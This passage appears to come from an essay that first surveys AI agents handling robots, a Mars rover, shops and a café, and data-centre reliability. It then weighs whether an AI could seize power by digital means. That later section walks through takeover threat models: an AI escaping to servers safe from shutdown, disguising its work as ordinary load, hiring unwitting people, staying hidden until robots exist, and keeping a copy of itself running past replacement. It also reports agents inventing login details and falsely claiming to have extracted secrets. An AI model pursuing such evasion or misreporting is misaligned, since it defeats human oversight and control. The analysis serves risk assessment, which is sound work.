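Most of these tasks were programming, such as reading the robot's camera or writing software to recognise the ball. Opus 4.7 could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it toward the start, but it still didn't control the pushes well enough to bring the ball back. The staff's own programs had failed at the same point, although people steering the robot by hand succeeded after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably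 do the same with more time and better supporting software.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) compared more models on more robots, mostly in simulation. A combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the test, but progress was uneven. When the models had to direct a simulated robot arm themselves, the best completed only 5.5% of the kitchen tasks. None got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor. In a navigation task with invisible walls, Opus 4.7 scored 3%, compared with 15% for the older Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.7 was much better at noticing that the robot had not turned far enough.

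### Practice, measurements and thinking time

Berman and colleagues tested generations of Claude on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a ball in the air with pinball flippers. First attempts were about equally good across most generations, but the newer models used feedback better and improved much more on later attempts. The simulator put everything back in place before each attempt, whereas a real robot that falls down the stairs may be too damaged to try again.

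Longer reasoning made little difference to most results and sometimes made them worse. A simple measurement often helped more. Every version tested navigated better with a compass reading. On a set of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate with the arm rose from 6% to 32% when it could point a cursor at an object and read off the distance. The models' failures on these tasks seem to have come more from missing information about position than from too little reasoning.

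Planning without feedback was harder. In one test, the models received a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to choose all the robot's movements in advance. They generally struggled at first, but Mythos Preview did well after one practice run. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a single trial, even after 20 practice runs.

Language models are also slow. Berman and colleagues estimate that keeping a legged robot upright takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produce one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator while each model generated a command. In practice, a language model would leave balance and grip to a separate program trained for the robot, like those described earlier. The MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* predicts that language models will spread to many kinds of machine this way, but says that the robots they control still perform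 far worse than those run by dedicated systems.

Berman and colleagues paired each language model with MolmoAct, a program trained to move the arm, and let the model accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. On familiar tasks, every pair did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode sound proposals too often. Its readiness to override MolmoAct helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself, where Mythos Preview was the only model that solved a significant share.

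### Losing track of the surroundings

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by giving them real jobs, studied whether language models could direct a simple household robot to deliver butter to somebody in an office (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025, *Butter-Bench*). The robot had wheels, a camera and a laser sensor but no arms, so the model only had to decide where to go and what to say. Each model tried the full delivery and five smaller tasks five times each, and three people did the same tasks by remote control.

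| Who directed the robot | Full delivery | Find the packages | Notice that the customer has moved | Wait for the pick-up | Average of all six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 40% | 100% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
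| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 95% |

With 30 runs per model, chance could explain most of the differences among the top five, but not the gap between them and the people. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained specially for robots, did no better than the general model.

Several failures came from acting before checking the result. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. Others came from losing track of the robot's position. Claude Opus 4.1 correctly suspected which bag held the butter, but it turned the robot too far while trying to get a better view and gave up because it was lost.

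The robot also drove down stairs. At first, the researchers had not told the models that it had wheels. Once they did, the models tried to avoid stairs but often could not tell them from ramps in the pictures. One model moved the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning and drove it over the edge.

Nobody seems to have repeated Butter-Bench with newer models, but Berman and colleagues informally tried some on a real robot dog and saw similar mistakes. Opus 4.6 judged that a bin to the left of a mark on its camera view was out of the way, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along with one leg. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards its target's reflection in a glass door until somebody stopped it. Every model failed to guide the robot around one loop of an office corridor using the camera alone, usually because it missed a turning or wrongly concluded that it had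 already turned.

### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover followed routes that Claude had planned. According to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), it covered 210 metres on the first drive and 246 on the second. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it as it drives. Human planners normally study the terrain and send the rover a list of waypoints, and it avoids small obstacles between them by itself. A mistake can end a mission, as happened after the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009.

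Unlike the office robots, Claude did not have to work out the layout while moving, because it had detailed pictures from orbit and a map of the slopes. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) also supplied data and experience from years of driving. Claude planned the route in ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables.

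The drivers made only minor changes to Claude's route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed sand ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided the route there into shorter segments than Claude had. Claude had not seen the ground-level images, so a more capable model with the same inputs might also have missed the ripples.

The engineers estimate that this method will halve the time they spend planning routes. Two successful drives are weak evidence of reliability, since a method that failed half the time would still succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time. The drives also don't show how often Claude's routes would fail without human review, because JPL reviewed both routes. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude was used.

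### Shops and a café

Running a shop tests whether an AI system can keep track of stock, staff and customers for months. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and Anthropic employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic, which had nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius, wrote afterwards that "we would not hire Claudius".

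Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, ran the shop. Weeks when the shop lost money largely disappeared. But the newer models also had better tools, including a stock list that showed what each item had cost, and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Staff had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. Anthropic would have had to run the old model with the new tools to find out how much the newer models themselves contributed.

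Anthropic added a second AI agent as the shopkeeper's manager, but this did little good. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The manager ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor backup. When an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, neither agent objected, and another employee had to tell them that American law forbids such contracts.

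People stocked the shelves, delivered the goods, handled problems with customers and checked purchases before the agent could pay. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal tried the system in their newsroom and talked it into giving away its whole stock.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs had moved on to full-size businesses within a year of the first vending machine. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating, while human baristas made the coffee.

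Mona was worse at knowing what the café had and needed. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits, and sometimes ordered the bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of the limited text it can consider at once. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven. The staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

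Those two errors need different remedies. An up-to-date stock list would prevent many repeated orders, even with the same model. To avoid the mistake with the eggs, Mona needed to connect the purchase with the equipment in the kitchen, which a more capable model might well do unaided.

Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects reports on Luna, a Claude agent that manages a shop for Andon Labs. By September, about five months after the shop opened, its $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to pick it up. Carson sometimes ignored Luna's instructions to check something in the back, because that would have left the shop floor unattended. In August Luna fired another worker, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*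 (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written.

The café was still struggling in November, with fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). But profit is a poor measure of the agents' ability, because many new cafés lose money and nobody ran a similar one with a human manager on the same budget. Counting ordering errors per month and recording the model's version would show more clearly whether newer models run shops better.

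### Laboratories

In GPT-5's protein experiment at Ginkgo, described earlier, software rejected any design that the laboratory's machines could not carry out, which prevented one kind of failure. People still handled the chemical supplies and improved the procedure. OpenAI and Ginkgo reported the result for one protein, so the best mixtures might not work as well for other proteins.

An automated laboratory can also misidentify what it has made. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had tried to make 58 new inorganic materials and had made 41 of them in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had mistaken known compounds for the predicted ones, which had more regular arrangements of atoms. The furnaces and robot arms worked, but if the critics are right, the system could not have learned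 much from results it misidentified.

People can also use AI to help them do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a series of biology tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core series, compared with five of the 76 without it. On one task, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Across all the tasks together, the AI group's success rate was estimated at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so AI may have helped modestly or not at all.

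AI helped novices much more in a separate study of biology problems that they could solve at a computer, where those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The two studies used different tasks and people, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the account of tacit knowledge, though, because a novice can follow correct advice and still handle the material badly. Both studies used models available in 2025. Repeating the laboratory trial with the same tasks and a 2026 model would be among the most useful tests of whether better advice can replace practice.

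### Robots at work

Companies that deploy robots publish videos of them more often than failure rates. One of the fuller accounts came from Figure, an American robot maker, in November 2025. Over 11 months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, its Figure 02 humanoids loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placements in each shift and no human intervention, but these were targets rather than measured rates. Even at 99%, the robots would have misplaced about 900 parts. The forearm broke most often because it packed motors, wiring and cooling into a small space, and Figure used that experience to redesign the wrist electronics for its next model. Better control software would not have stopped the wiring from wearing out, though a more capable designer might have found the weakness sooner on a test bench.

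Practice on real machines can reduce failures quickly. In November 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported on a robot control model called π*0.6, which learned from its own attempts and from people who stepped in to correct it. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this training more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. The measurements compared performance on the same tasks, and the improvement came from experience and human correction rather than from a more intelligent model.

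Self-driving cars have by far the longest record. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The cars can ask remote staff for advice when they are unsure. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. The cars had instructions to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But many cars also asked staff to confirm the situation. Each request was reasonable on its own, but because the power cut was their common cause, they arrived at about the same time. The staff fell behind, and some cars stood still and blocked traffic.

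## Whether an AI could gain power by digital means alone

A program that only sends messages and moves money does not have to cross a dark junction, as Waymo's cars do. Some people who worry about AI therefore think physical failures would do little to stop it from gaining power. In their view, it could earn or steal money, break into computer systems, and persuade or pay people to do physical tasks.

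### The case for the digital route

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, that an AI could gain power by digital means without being superintelligent. Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training it takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The same computing power could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky thinks we would worry if that many skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, so we should also worry about AIs without bodies.

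People could switch off the AIs' servers, so the AIs would need some that were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests they might recruit human allies to rent servers and property, or make a company's computers appear busy with ordinary work. They could then earn money, do research and recruit more people. Even if people allowed only a few AIs to run, one that escaped could start the same process, because anyone with money can rent more computing power.

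Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to need fewer copies and less help. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their story about an AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Sable invents microscopic factories and covers the Earth with power plants only later.

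Human criminals have already shown that some ways of gaining power by digital means can work. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. AI agents have also hired people, for example at the café and shop run by Andon Labs.

But both stories eventually move into the physical world. Karnofsky's AIs build factories, robots and military equipment, and Sable builds power plants. The claim is that an AI could start without robots and get them later, so its plausibility depends largely on how far the AI could get before it needed them.

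### When programs surprise their makers

Digital action has its own reality gap, because other people's networks may not behave as a program's maker expects. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. He did not intend it to do damage. The program checked whether a machine already had a copy, and would normally stop if it did. But Morris feared that administrators would fake the signal that a copy was present, so he made the program copy itself anyway one time in seven.

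Morris underestimated how often the copies would try each machine. A machine they tried 70 times a day would gain about ten extra copies a day, and those copies then tried other machines. Computers slowed to a standstill within hours. By a common estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 machines then on the internet. A friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. A trial on a few isolated computers would probably have revealed the error, so better planning could have prevented this failure.

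NotPetya, a destructive program from 2017, also spread further than its makers probably wanted. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for the attack, which began in Ukraine. The program disabled computers at multinational companies, including the shipping company Maersk, and reached Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. The White House estimated total damage at about $10 billion.

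Maersk recovered partly because of a power cut. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the attack had wiped almost every copy of the data Maersk needed to rebuild its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a blackout had taken the machine holding it offline. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew with it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who took it to England. A physical accident that the attackers could hardly have foreseen limited the effect of a digital attack.

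Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, had a narrower purpose. It damaged centrifuges that Iran was using to enrich uranium. The New York Times reported in 2011 that Israel had tested it on real centrifuges of the same type. The makers had to know how spinning machines would respond, which they could not learn from the program's code alone. By one outside estimate, Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran soon replaced. It also spread to about 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with the target.

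AI agents also make errors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which the AI model sometimes invented login details or claimed to have extracted secret information that was actually public. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that some of its models had treated real systems as simulated despite considerable evidence that they were real.

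Such errors may matter less on a network than in a factory because a program can often try again at little cost. But a failed attempt can also warn the defenders. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure has a probability d of getting the attacker caught. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is

s / (s + (1 − s)d).

If an attacker can keep trying until it succeeds or is caught, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success and each failure a 10% chance of getting it caught, its overall chance of success is about 34%. If a more capable attacker has a 20% chance of success per attempt and a 2% chance of being caught per failure, its overall chance is 93%. Greater ability therefore helps a great deal when one success is enough. For an attacker that needs thousands of systems to keep working for it, the chance of success is closer to the product of the chances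 for each system.

### Failures in data centres

The computers that run an AI can also break. *MCCL* (October 2026) repeats an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. Even if each chip's network link lasted five years on average, the first failure would come in less than half an hour. Five years is about 43,800 hours, and dividing that by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

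*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, 78% of them caused by hardware. For 100,000 GPUs, the researchers put the interval between failures at 18 minutes. Each failure stopped the whole job for ten minutes, so only 44% of the time went into training. They then divided the cluster into groups so that the others could continue while one restarted, which raised the useful share to 80%.

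Comparison with Meta's earlier figures shows that failures can become rarer per machine but more frequent overall. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, or about eight a day. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.9 a day per 1,000 servers. The later job's rate was about two fifths lower, but it used twice as many GPUs, so it had about nine interruptions a day.

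These figures exaggerate the difficulty of keeping a finished AI running, because a training job needs its chips to work together, while separate copies of an AI can carry on when one machine stops. Software can also fix many faults. According to *Leto* (2026), restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that 128 second-hand GPUs had 58 incidents in a year, and that only eight of those incidents required new parts.

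Those eight still needed a person to install a replacement part. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher rates from IBM, whose hardware failed at 2–5% a month and often needed repair by the supplier. If these rates apply to whole machines and stay constant, and nobody repairs anything, the share of machines still working falls as follows.

| Failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
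|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% a year (second-hand cluster) | 94% | 72% | 52% |
| 2% a month | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| 5% a month | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

An AI with plenty of spare machines could last for years without new chips, as long as it had power and cooling. Losing either would stop every machine in the building. Backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) found that faults in the building or its surroundings accounted for 13% of repair tickets in one ByteDance cluster, compared with 41% for hardware and 46% for software.

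The need for electricity also limits how many AIs could hide. A leading chip from 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies if none are wasted. Including its share of the server and cooling, it uses roughly 1,400 watts, or 140 per copy. All 300 million copies would need about 42 gigawatts, the output of about forty large nuclear reactors. A site using 10 megawatts could run about 70,000 copies. Even with newer chips, which need less power for the same work, a hidden AI workforce would probably be closer in size to a large company than to a country, though it could still be dangerous.

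### Hiring and deceiving people

An AI limited to digital means could pay people to replace parts, sign leases and move equipment, but it would then face the same delays and errors as any employer. Workers may ignore instructions that make no sense to them, as Luna's clerk did, and an AI hiding its purpose would find it harder to explain why an odd task mattered.

A bank robbery in 2016 shows how people can both help and hinder such a plan. Thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and ordered 35 transfers, worth nearly $1 billion, from its account in New York. Banks stopped most of them, including one for $20 million that failed because somebody had misspelled the word "foundation". The $81 million that got through went to the Philippines, where accomplices moved much of it through casinos. The need for cash exposed some of the thieves' helpers, and a Philippine court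 later convicted the manager of the bank branch that had paid out the money.

Each person who knows the purpose of a plan can expose it. Suppose 50 people know, and each has a 2% chance of exposing it in any year. The plan has a 36% chance of staying secret for one year and a 5% chance for three. If only five people know, the chance of it staying secret for three years is 74%.

An AI could keep the number of people who know its plan small by hiring most helpers for tasks that look ordinary. A technician hired to replace a power supply, for example, would know nothing about the plan. This makes the use of human labour much more plausible, but it restricts the AI to work that looks ordinary to banks and neighbours too. Secrecy can also leave helpers without facts they need, as it did with the Eagle Claw pilots.

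### Damage, influence and power

How much these limits matter depends on what the AI is trying to do. Causing damage is the least demanding goal, since the NotPetya malware did billions of dollars' worth while out of its makers' control. Gaining influence requires banks, networks and people to keep working, so an AI seeking it would have to avoid that kind of damage. It could also gain influence openly, by being useful. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of spreading AI through the economy because doing so is profitable.

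Holding power means stopping other people from taking it back. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants played senior officials advising the president after a massive cyberattack. After a week of game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading through networks worldwide. Many participants thought the government lacked the means to respond and that an effective response might be almost impossible once the agents had spread so far. Participants also wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, so confusion about the culprit could give an AI time.

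The exercises don't show that agents could spread so widely, because the designers wrote that into the scenario. Kraus also points out that defenders could use cheap AI models to watch more capable ones, and that billions of other AI agents might oppose a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that those agents could side with one another instead, because people wouldn't know how to control them. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

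### Surviving without people

Another RAND study from 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team examined three scenarios and found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, but could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate heating of the climate.

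Vermeer's team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim for it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without human maintenance. The last is necessary because a disaster would kill or scatter the people who run power stations and data centres before it had killed everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's judgement that the infrastructure AI currently depends on would then almost certainly shut down.

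*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people. The Netherlands, for example, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked over anything further, and it could hire people to do what it could not.

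This is a good objection to treating extinction as the test of whether AI is dangerous. An AI that ruled over living people would still have technicians, so it would not need to survive alone. But the German occupation of the Netherlands is a poor guide to digital power, because Germany already had an army there and kept one there for five years. An AI without its own forces would have to control someone else's, and those soldiers could stop obeying, as could the technicians.

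An AI that suddenly lost all human help would have to secure its own electricity and cooling within days, spare parts within months, and new chips perhaps only after several years. A small robot workforce that could run a power station might therefore keep the AI going for a while, long before robots could run the whole supply chain that Sokolsky described in 2022.

### Waiting for robots

An AI might avoid the problem by cooperating until people had built enough robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced a worker costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Companies would therefore want to build as many such robots as they could, without any persuasion from the AI. The AI would not need to own the robots either. RAND warns that a software update could one day put millions of robots already in use under the control of a hostile AI.

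In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe how the transition might go. At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could double in number about once a year. Binder estimates a similar rate by a different method, and told Moorhouse that this rate could hold even under heavy regulation.

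Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. They then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and often more than two years in the West. Precision gears for the joints would be the scarcest parts, since the world makes only enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible.

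Those figures allow a rough estimate of when robots could take over maintenance from people. Suppose production reaches 10 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, and that each robot, working day and night, does the work of four people. About 800 million people work in industry worldwide, so replacing them would take 200 million robots, which would exist by about the end of 2034. If an AI needed only a tenth of that workforce to maintain its own chips, power stations and robot factories, it would have enough by early 2032.

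That is four to seven years after capable robots arrive, far less than the 30 years Sokolsky forecast. It could take longer, because the estimate uses the top of the plausible range and doesn't account for robots wearing out. It could also take less time, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the expansion, and they largely leave out robots that build robots.

However, a fast-growing economy may still depend on people. Binder points out that if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. But such an economy could stop if those people left. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few thousand specialists who know how to build and repair them could matter more than millions of robots. An AI would have to acquire their know-how, including the parts they had never written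 down, before it could do without them.

Waiting carries risks for the AI as well. If it had a 10% chance of being discovered each year, it would have a 66% chance of remaining undiscovered for four years and a 48% chance for seven. An AI that simply did its job would give people less to discover, which is why Karnofsky imagines the AIs mostly behaving themselves until they could win. But companies often replace their models within a year or two, so to benefit from the robots, an AI would have to keep a copy of itself running somewhere or rely on its successors to want the same things.
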